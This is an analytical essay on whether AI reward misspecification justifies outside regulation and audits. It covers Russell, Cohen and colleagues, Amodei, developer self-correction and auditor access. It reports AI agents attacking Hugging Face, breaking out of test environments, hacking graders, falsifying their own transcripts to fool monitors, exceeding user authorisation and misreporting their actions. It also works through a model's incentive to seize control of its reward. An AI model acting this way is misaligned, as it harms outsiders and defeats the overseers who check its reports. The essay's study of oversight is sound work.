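Russell considers language models a worse case because nobody knows what their objectives are. People write to serve goals, such as persuading a reader or selling a product, and a model that learns to imitate their words may pick up the goals too. He cites Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which kept telling a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It is debatable whether this counts as misspecification. One argument that it does is that imitating human text is a poor proxy for being helpful, and a model that sounds like a lovesick person may be imitating well. But Russell's main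 complaint is that nobody can find out which goals a model has acquired, and that would be a problem even if the proxy were perfect. The Midas problem probably fits current models better than it fitted the chatbots of 2023, because developers now train models much more heavily on explicit rewards.

Russell argues that AI systems pursue objectives that are misspecified or unknown, and that capable systems with bad objectives can do grave harm. He makes the case for regulation by analogy with other industries. In nuclear power, aviation, medicine and sandwich-making, a provider has to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. He thinks the same should apply to AI, and that a provider who cannot show that a system is safe should not be able to sell it.

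Russell admits that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Regulators also cannot require an approved design, as they can for nuclear plants, because no AI design with reasonably assured safety exists. He therefore proposes basic requirements that are necessary for safety but not sufficient. A system should not copy itself, break into other computers or defame real people, and its provider must have a proven way to shut down the system and any copies. If a system breaks the rules on behaviour, it should come off the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. Russell also calls for licensed providers, a register of systems and a new agency with the power to make rules, because legislation alone cannot keep up. He points out that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had to add a section on language models, which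 they had not foreseen.

These measures fall short of the principle behind them, which requires proof before sale. No number of tests in which a system does not copy itself can prove that it never will. In practice, the developer would have to pass some tests and would face a penalty if the system misbehaved later. Russell expects the penalty to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable and controllable, which seems reasonable. Market withdrawal also has no effect on a system that is not for sale. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was a break-in of the kind Russell lists, but the agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

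The argument relies directly on steps 1 and 3. It relies on step 2 only for the claim that greater intelligence makes a bad objective more dangerous, which Russell asserts without much evidence. Its main attraction is that it depends very little on step 4, because if developers have to show that their systems are safe, a regulator need not first establish that they would have been careless. Russell does note that in the voluntary commitments of July 2023, developers promised only to give "significant attention" to unacceptable behaviour.

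His testimony says least about whether outsiders could judge a developer's evidence (part of step 5) and whether the rules would be worth the burden they impose (step 6). On the burden, he notes that an American restaurant needs about ten permits and that roughly 50,000 new restaurants still open each year. This shows that licensing need not stifle an industry. But restaurant inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, so the example doesn't show that outsiders could judge an AI developer's evidence.

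### Systems that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* that Russell also co-authored, argues that for some systems testing cannot supply the proof. It focuses on long-term planning agents, particularly reinforcement learning systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such a system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to remove people's control, given the opportunity.

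Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 on each day that people approve of its work, and they approve on 80 percent of days. It could instead spend 30 days taking control of the reward, earning nothing, and then collect 1 every day. Cooperating earns more over 100 days (80 versus 70), but taking control earns more over 1,000 days (970 versus 800). If people never withheld the reward, cooperating for 1,000 days would earn 1,000, and the system would gain nothing by taking control.

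The system's chance of success also matters. If a failed attempt to take control brings no reward, an attempt over 1,000 days is worthwhile only if it would succeed more than about 82 percent of the time. A weaker system that would probably fail does better by cooperating, and so does a stronger one that recognises a test in which it has no real chance of taking control. Both would pass the test, and neither result would be strong evidence of what the stronger system would do once it had a real opportunity.

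The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Michael Cohen was a research fellow, describes the resulting dilemma in its summary of the article, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). To find out whether a system would try to escape human control, a tester may have to give it an opportunity to do so. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.
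2. If it succeeded, the result could be human extinction.
3. Tests are unlikely to reveal whether it has this tendency.
4. Therefore developers should not be permitted to build such agents, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The proposal also includes mandatory reporting, which would presumably help a regulator to learn of a prohibited system before a developer finishes it.

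The argument for a ban needs something like Russell's burden of proof, the judgement that developers should not build what they cannot show to be safe, because a system that nobody can test might still be harmless. Other kinds of evidence might also replace tests. Russell hopes that researchers will eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, and the argument for a ban would not apply to such systems.

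The first premise is open to Turner's objection that training on a reward does not usually make the reward a model's goal. Cohen and colleagues in effect reply that the problem extends beyond reward, because long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to thwart human control. This answers his objection only if training produces systems that consistently pursue some long-term goal.

The third premise is hard to check against current models. The July attack began in a test, so testing does reveal some dangerous behaviour. But Cohen and colleagues make their claim about more capable planners, which might hide their plans, so the evidence from 2026 neither refutes nor directly supports it.

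A ban would also require a regulator to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" before anyone builds them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, proposes basing the rules on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously. Such rules would be easier to apply to an existing system than to a planned one, for which a regulator would have to rely on the resources the developer intends to use or on the abilities of earlier models.

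This argument relies on step 1 in an unusual way. The reward could match people's judgement on every task and still be dangerous, because taking control of the reward would score higher than doing any of the tasks. The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. Step 4 matters less, because even a careful developer could not make an untestable system safe by testing it more, although a developer convinced of the danger might decide on its own not to build it. Step 5 changes its meaning, because outsiders would have to detect forbidden projects and control resources rather than detect bad behaviour. The premises do not settle step 6, since a ban would also give up whatever good such agents might do.

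### A limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues also conclude that developers should not build some systems, but their reason is that nobody can predict where further optimisation becomes harmful. They argue that the intended objective is hard to specify and that there may be no precise objective to find. People disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires, and experiments show that even one person's preferences are often inconsistent.

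Maier and colleagues argue that adding a rule against seeking power or resisting correction might not prevent the worst outcomes, because defining such behaviour precisely is itself a specification problem. Even with a perfect definition, training would not guarantee that the model followed the rule.

Maier and colleagues then introduce a second unknown point, the level of capability at which people can no longer contain a system. Their argument needs this second point because a decline in true value is often reversible. A developer who trains a model too far can go back to an earlier version, much as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can change the proxy. Nobody could do this after an irreversible loss of control. Since developers cannot locate either point in advance, Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimisation. They suggest that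 developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict a model's size or design so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

It is hard to see how anyone would choose the margin, because stopping safely below a threshold requires at least a rough lower estimate of where it is, and the argument starts from the claim that nobody can locate it. A regulator could cap optimisation at the level existing systems have undergone without disaster, but that limit would be based on experience rather than the theory. Restricting model size might not help much either, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the size of the language model barely changed where the gold score peaked.

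If training methods can make equally capable models differ as much in gaming as Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 did in Thaman's tests, a single cap on capability or training would also restrict the better-behaved model as tightly as the worse one. Maier and colleagues could fairly reply that behaviour on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to behaviour past the breaking point, but this makes the right level for the cap even harder to determine.

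The paper supports step 1 best. Its case for steps 2 and 3 is weaker because it treats severe failure as a plausible default and assumes instrumental convergence. It lacks steps 4, 5 and 6 of an argument for external oversight because it does not say who should set the limit or make developers keep to it. A developer could accept every premise and adopt a limit voluntarily. The paper does mention the economic, scientific and military potential that drives companies to build more autonomous systems, and this may be why a voluntary limit would not last. But a case for regulation based on that remark would need an argument about competition that the paper does not make.

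### Checking what developers claim

Outside checks could also help because developers' own evidence is incomplete or misleading. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's post about the boat race and now runs Anthropic, proposed such checks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants every leading developer to accept *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

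Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development, neither of which depends on misspecification. First, AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand and control. Second, he fears that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He mentions that the agents tried to hack the grader, which is a form of specification gaming, but he treats this as one of several signs of misalignment and does not trace it to a flawed proxy.

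Amodei wants to use outsiders so that others can verify a developer's promise to slow down. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his blunter admission in the same essay that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions. These are good reasons for outside checks, but they don't depend on training objectives being misspecified.

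Asma R Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, uses misspecification to argue for outside oversight in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. She links reward hacking to competition between developers on public benchmarks, where a company whose models put safety ahead of reward may fall behind. She cites Goodhart's law and concludes that rules alone will not solve the problem. She argues that companies should have to produce verifiable evidence that their safety controls work, and that auditors should have continuous access that a company cannot withdraw.

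Unlike Amodei's two reasons, Shora's argument connects the flawed proxy to the developer's incentives. But she does not explain why Goodhart's law would undermine rules but not audits. She is also sceptical of private auditors, who may have conflicts of interest and can see only what a company shows them. She notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to get the full data and could not query the model involved.

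A more specific argument combines points from Amodei and Shora. Developers judge their models partly by test scores, which specification gaming can distort, so a developer may make a false claim about a model in good faith. People outside the company should therefore check such claims.

How much specification gaming supports the case for oversight depends on what the gamed test measures. Much of the recorded gaming inflates measures of ability, as o3's did on the GSO benchmark. If anything, an inflated ability score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The greater worry is a result that makes a model look safer than it is, as a conversational test would have done for the models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments.

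An outside auditor who ran the same conversational test on those models would have got the same misleadingly reassuring result. A different kind of evidence would help, such as records of the model's work on long tasks or details of how the developer trained it, but the developer could examine these without an outsider. Specification gaming is therefore a reason for better checks, but it does not by itself show who should carry them out. That depends on step 4. To support that step, Shora cites competition between companies, and Amodei cites the company's control over what it publishes.

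Checks are also of limited use if nobody knows how to fix the problems they find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful development can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz's doubt is justified, an evaluator might truthfully report that a company had followed all its safety practices even though those practices were inadequate.

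### Inspection and limits together

Cohen and colleagues' argument weakens the case for any system of oversight that relies on tests to clear the most capable agents. If a dangerous agent can pass, a licence based on passing means little. A failed test is still informative, so Russell's rule that a system must come off the market when it breaks into other computers would work even if a clean record proves nothing. An evaluator can also check how much computing power a company used, what rewards it trained on and whether it reported its incidents, without relying on the behaviour of a model that may know it is being tested.

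Russell can consistently support both inspection and a ban. If developers must show that a system is safe before deploying it, and no one can show this, they are not allowed to deploy it. Where even building the system is dangerous, the same reasoning leads to a ban on building it. He had already suggested this in his 2023 testimony, when he said that further development toward human-level general AI, with the safety methods and understanding of the time, was likely to create unacceptable risk.

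Limits on building AI systems also depend on inspection. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes this point about Amodei's proposal to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. Cold War arms agreements could cap missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. According to the article, Amodei accepts that companies might game limits on the inputs to AI development. If so, a limit on optimisation or a ban on certain agents would need inspectors inside the companies, even if the case for it had nothing to do with tests.

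Amodei's own proposals increasingly combine the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. A government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. This arrangement is close to Russell's burden of proof. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was also proposing legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely, although he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

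A speed limit is weaker than the limit Maier and colleagues want, because a developer can still reach the point where optimisation becomes harmful, only more slowly. The extra time helps if evaluators can notice a decline soon after it begins and the developer can still go back. It would not help if the first clear sign were an irreversible loss of control.

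## Whether developers would correct the problem by themselves

A company that sells AI models has a reason to fix a model that games its tasks, because gaming makes the model a worse product. A customer who asks a coding agent for working software and gets a program that only passes the tests will complain or go to a competitor. If that pressure is strong enough, step 4 of the argument fails, and misspecification gives outsiders little reason to step in.

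### The case for leaving it to developers

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that the same techniques often make a model both safer and more useful. Users will pay more for a model that does what they ask, so developers would fund much of this work without outside pressure. Developers also have the best means of correcting a bad objective, since they can inspect the reward, change the training tasks and go back to an earlier version of the model.

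Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company correcting problems in its own training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and their scoring) for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

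To see what uncorrected faults in training environments might do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that could be gamed. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the released models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also named its training environments as a source of its recent trouble. Both companies therefore have a reason, independent of regulation, to keep their training tasks free of such faults.

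Correction may also be getting easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents then shared their results and tried again.

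The score was itself a proxy, and the researchers took care to make it hard to game. It was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero, however well it did on the others. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements carried over.

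The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had proposed remedies for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, at a cost of about $4 an hour per agent. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they made roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

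In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If a weaker model can do most of the work of correcting a stronger one, developers have little excuse for leaving known faults in place.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also supports the optimistic view. It stopped training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It halted work on its most capable models again in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI had by then barred internet access during this training.

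OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Yet it was better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Its ability and its tendency to exceed authorisation may be connected, since an agent that keeps working around obstacles is more likely to work around limits its user set on purpose. OpenAI gave up a more capable model, at least for a time, rather than release it with these faults. But customers also dislike agents that misreport their work, so a company that cared only about its product might have made the same decision.

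### Faults that nobody notices

A developer loses customers over a fault only if somebody notices it. Suppose a model has 100 ways of gaming its tasks, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and its developer fixes 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are subtle. The product is much better, but customers are unlikely to report most of the gaming that is left.

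Anthropic's own searches show that a serious failure can stay hidden for months. In July 2026, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked through about 141,000 test records and found the three break-ins it reported that month. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The scale of this effort suggests that Anthropic wanted to find such failures, but it began looking only after another company's models had caused a public incident. OpenAI has also reviewed its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

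Developers have to balance routine checks against speed. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, which left a flawed environment in use for longer. This can happen without bad faith. A late product is noticed immediately, while a fault missed in one of many training tasks may never be traced to the person who approved it.

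Automated researchers don't remove this difficulty, because they need a score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or very rare fault has no benchmark for their agents to work on. Testing for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would also take far longer than the study's half-hour experiments. The team worries that progress on safety could therefore fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

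A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced any method that the study reported as its best. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Harm to people who are not customers

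*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment* from *social alignment*. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever creates and runs it. It has social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed to do what he wants and he has a reason to change it. If he doesn't care, the system is doing what he wants and it is a problem only for society. The system and its proxy objective are the same in both cases. The evidence that real recommender systems increase polarisation is weak, but the distinction applies to any harm that the operator can ignore.

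Economists call such a harm an *externality* because it falls on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. A developer has no commercial reason to prevent it unless somebody makes the developer pay, for instance through a lawsuit. Korinek and Balwit add that operators may have too little incentive even to find out about such harms. They do not think society should eliminate every externality. Most people accept, for example, that a company hurts its competitors when it improves its product. Since people also disagree about much of what AI systems should do, Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against a broad consensus.

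Partial progress on safety can make external harm more likely, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". To illustrate with invented figures, suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit society as a whole, including the developer, by $30 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost society $10 trillion. On average, the developer gains from releasing the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but society gains only if it is below 0.3 percent.

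At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the developer would withhold the model out of self-interest. If safety work reduced the chance to 5 percent, the developer would release it, and society would face an expected loss of $500 billion in return for a benefit of $30 billion. Making the model safer would therefore make the world more dangerous. How wide the valley is in practice depends on how much of the risk developers bear themselves, and Guest and colleagues did not try to measure that.

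### The cost of waiting

A developer that delays a model to fix it bears the whole cost of the delay and loses customers to its competitors. The delay may also do little to protect the public if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Even a company that would like everyone to slow down can therefore decide not to slow down alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which fits this reasoning. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the same month, it discarded the three days of training. The two decisions are consistent, because repeating three days of work costs far less than stopping for as long as a problem takes to solve. They also suggest that a developer's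 record of fixing small faults is a poor guide to what it would do about an expensive one.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can bear a short delay. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Gray Swan measured a low gaming rate for GPT-6.2, which suggests that the extra time was useful. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

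But two months is not long, and the companies were still competing. The new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and OpenAI advertised that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Nobody yet knows whether either company would hold back its best model for a year while the other kept releasing new ones. Anthropic says a company can decide on its own to put safety before speed, but slowing the whole industry requires coordination between companies and government. It wants a mechanism for that coordination as soon as possible. Anthropic may be acknowledging that companies struggle to slow down alone, though a company may also have commercial reasons to want limits on its rivals.

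### Telling careful developers from careless ones

Buyers might reward careful developers if they could tell which ones were careful. If thorough checks raise a developer's costs but buyers cannot tell whether it has done them, they have no reason to pay more for its models. The developer then earns less than a competitor that only claims to have done the checks. Guest and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer chooses work that makes it look safe over work that reduces risk. The more common this is, the less a sincere developer gains from describing its precautions.

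A developer's account of a problem can be sincere and still wrong. When Anthropic first reported its models' break-ins, it said they were closer to operational failures and that the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased against strong evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. Readers of the first report could hardly have discovered this themselves, because Anthropic held the records containing the evidence.

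Hatheway (2026) argues in the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. Independent researchers often cannot get full access to a developer's models and training data, and lack the computing power to repeat its tests. Finished products are somewhat easier to evaluate, because large customers can try them out and Gray Swan and others compare them publicly. But these tests reveal little about how many warnings a company overrode during training, or what its unreleased models did.

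### The company as an optimiser of proxies

In a more ambitious version of step 4, the developer has the same defect as its models. A company pursues revenue, market share and benchmark scores, which are measurable stand-ins for the good it is supposed to do. Korinek and Balwit count companies as agents because it is often useful to describe them as pursuing goals. If Goodhart's law applies to companies too, asking a developer to correct a misspecified objective means relying on an organisation that has one itself.

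The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in a 1991 paper on employees with several tasks. When an employer can measure one task but not another, and the employee has limited time and attention for both, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, and the employee would do a reasonable amount of it for a fixed salary, the employer may do best to offer no bonus.

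Suppose a team divides ten weeks between making a model more capable and looking for hidden faults, and the value of its work is the weeks spent on one multiplied by the weeks spent on the other. An even split produces a value of 25. If a bonus for capability moves the split to nine weeks on capability and one on faults, the value falls to 9, even though capability work, the part being measured, has nearly doubled.

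AI developers are in a similar position, since their investors and customers can see revenue and test scores but not a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Developers partly do this by having separate safety teams. But someone senior still has to choose between the two kinds of work, and that person answers for the company's results.

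Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare AI objectives with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract covers every situation, because the parties cannot foresee them all or describe them exactly. Laws, customs and common sense fill the gaps. For example, a worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same unwritten rules.

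A company differs from a model in that it already operates under laws and customs, and its staff understand what its targets are for. They can object, resign or change the targets. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features, which a company that maximised only its next quarter's revenue would be unlikely to do. Training adjusts a model toward higher reward, but nothing adjusts a company's every decision toward higher revenue in the same way. Market pressure works slowly, and a company with patient investors can resist it for years.

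The analogy holds better inside a company, wherever people's pay or promotion depends on a narrow target and they don't see the harm. In one respect a company is also harder to correct than most models, because it can lobby over the laws that apply to it and choose which test results to advertise. Sometimes the same proxy measures both the company's success and the model's. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was trained partly on users' approval, which is also a sign of commercial success. OpenAI noticed the problem because the update flattered users excessively. A milder version that pleased users without attracting complaints might have looked like an improvement to everyone involved.

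### Which faults developers have reason to fix

Developers have good reason to fix faults that their customers suffer from, can notice and will blame on the company. These faults include broken code, false reports of success and agents that ignore their instructions. Anthropic's repairs to its training tasks and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 show developers acting on this incentive, sometimes despite real losses. For these faults, step 4 is mostly false, although a developer may still need time to find a fix.

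Developers have much less incentive to correct a fault when users like it, as with mild flattery, or when the harm falls on somebody else. They also have little incentive to prevent a rare disaster that would cost far more than the company could pay, or to correct a fault that takes so long to fix that competitors would pull ahead. Some developers will act in these cases because their staff care about the consequences, but that can change when those people leave or the company comes under pressure.

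Publicity can make harm to others damaging to the developer too. The attack harmed Hugging Face as an outsider, not as a customer, yet it led OpenAI to stop training, strengthen its controls and review what its other agents had done. Developers therefore have the least incentive to correct a problem when a model harms outsiders and only the developer's own records would reveal the harm. Nobody can tell from public evidence how common such cases are, because the known cases are those that a developer found and chose to disclose, or that a victim noticed.

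## What an outside overseer needs to see, and what makes it independent

To find misspecification, an outside overseer has to compare what the developer rewarded with what people wanted and with what the model does. Only the behaviour of released models is easy to observe from outside. The rewards are in the developer's training code, and the most serious misbehaviour may involve models that the developer never releases. An overseer's findings therefore depend heavily on what the developer lets it see.

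### What each level of access reveals

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read its answers. This is enough to catch gaming that shows in the results, such as a program that passes the known tests and fails on everything else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. An auditor can easily repeat the queries and needs no theory of how the model works inside. Black-box access is also less risky for the company than deeper access.

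The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since it holds only if the test resembles practice and the model does not treat the two differently. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model games one task in 10,000 in some serious way, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while customers who give the same model a million tasks a day would encounter about 100 cases a day. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can also make the same mistakes as the people who rated answers in training, like the raters who thought the robot claw was holding the object.

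Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, including code, data and internal evaluation results. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little to readers who don't know how much the auditor could examine. This paper is compatible with the previous one, as it explains why the minimum described there is not enough.

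An auditor can learn more from an agent's transcripts than from its answers alone. A transcript records each action the agent took and sometimes its written reasoning, so it can show that the agent copied a correct answer from a leaked file. The actions can reveal an exploit that the reasoning never mentions, as they did in Thaman's tests. When the actions look innocent, the reasoning can still show what the agent was trying to do. An outsider usually needs the developer's cooperation to read the reasoning in full.

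An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly to see what behaviour emerges, or examine its internal activity while it runs, as well as question it. Internal activity can show signs of trouble that a model's answers do not, as OpenAI found with the version of GPT-4o it trained on examples of gaming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and elsewhere, argues that greater assurance will probably require this kind of access. But the weights contain no record of what the developer rewarded. An auditor could establish that a model flatters its users without learning whether a reward encouraged the flattery or the model picked it up from human writing.

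The proxy itself is visible only in the reward functions and training environments. An auditor with access to them can submit a cheating solution to the scorer and see whether it passes, before any model has learned to cheat. Anthropic's review of its own environments in April 2026 suggests that auditors may find many problems. This kind of inspection would miss most misgeneralisation, because a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as happened in CoinRun. The auditor also has to decide what the intended objective is. If a reward is based on users' approval, for example, the auditor must judge whether approval is what the public wants from the model.

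An overseer can learn from staff and internal records what a company knew and what it did about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and accounts of computing use among the things auditors should see. Such records could reveal that reviewers had repeatedly dismissed warnings about a flawed environment, which no test of the model would show, but they cannot reveal a fault that nobody at the company noticed.

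Auditors distinguish between *reasonable assurance*, a positive conclusion that something meets a standard, and *limited assurance*, which roughly means that the auditor found no sign that it falls short. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors need a minimum of access to give reasonable assurance, and that with less they can offer only limited assurance. The paper is about auditors employed by the developer, but the point applies equally to outsiders. If a company requires every training environment to pass a review, an auditor who cannot open the environments or the review records can confirm that the requirement exists but not that it works.

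Developers can reasonably object to deeper access. Both papers warn that it could expose model weights and trade secrets to leaks or theft, and a thief could use a stolen model without any of its developer's safeguards. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

### What METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

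The investigators could not query the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They learned some details about how OpenAI trained and used the model, but OpenAI removed some of these from the published report to protect its intellectual property.

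The investigators' first set of transcripts was seriously incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR checked the set against a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and found the agents that had written only three of those 15 in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time METR could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

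The fuller data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had intercepted the command. METR found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, though it could not rule out subtler tampering.

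Transcripts are weaker evidence when the agents can interfere with the recording. An auditor would need to compare them with an independent record that the agents cannot reach. The agents' written reasoning seems to have been more reliable in this case, since METR found no evidence that they had manipulated it to fool the scorer. METR is not sure why, but suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to consider how it would look to a scorer.

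A test of OpenAI's finished products would probably have revealed little of this. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the unreleased model, which OpenAI told METR it did not intend for production. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that screen for cyberattacks. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

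Some of the agents ran for days and exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An auditor who questioned one model at a time would probably not have recreated these unusual conditions.

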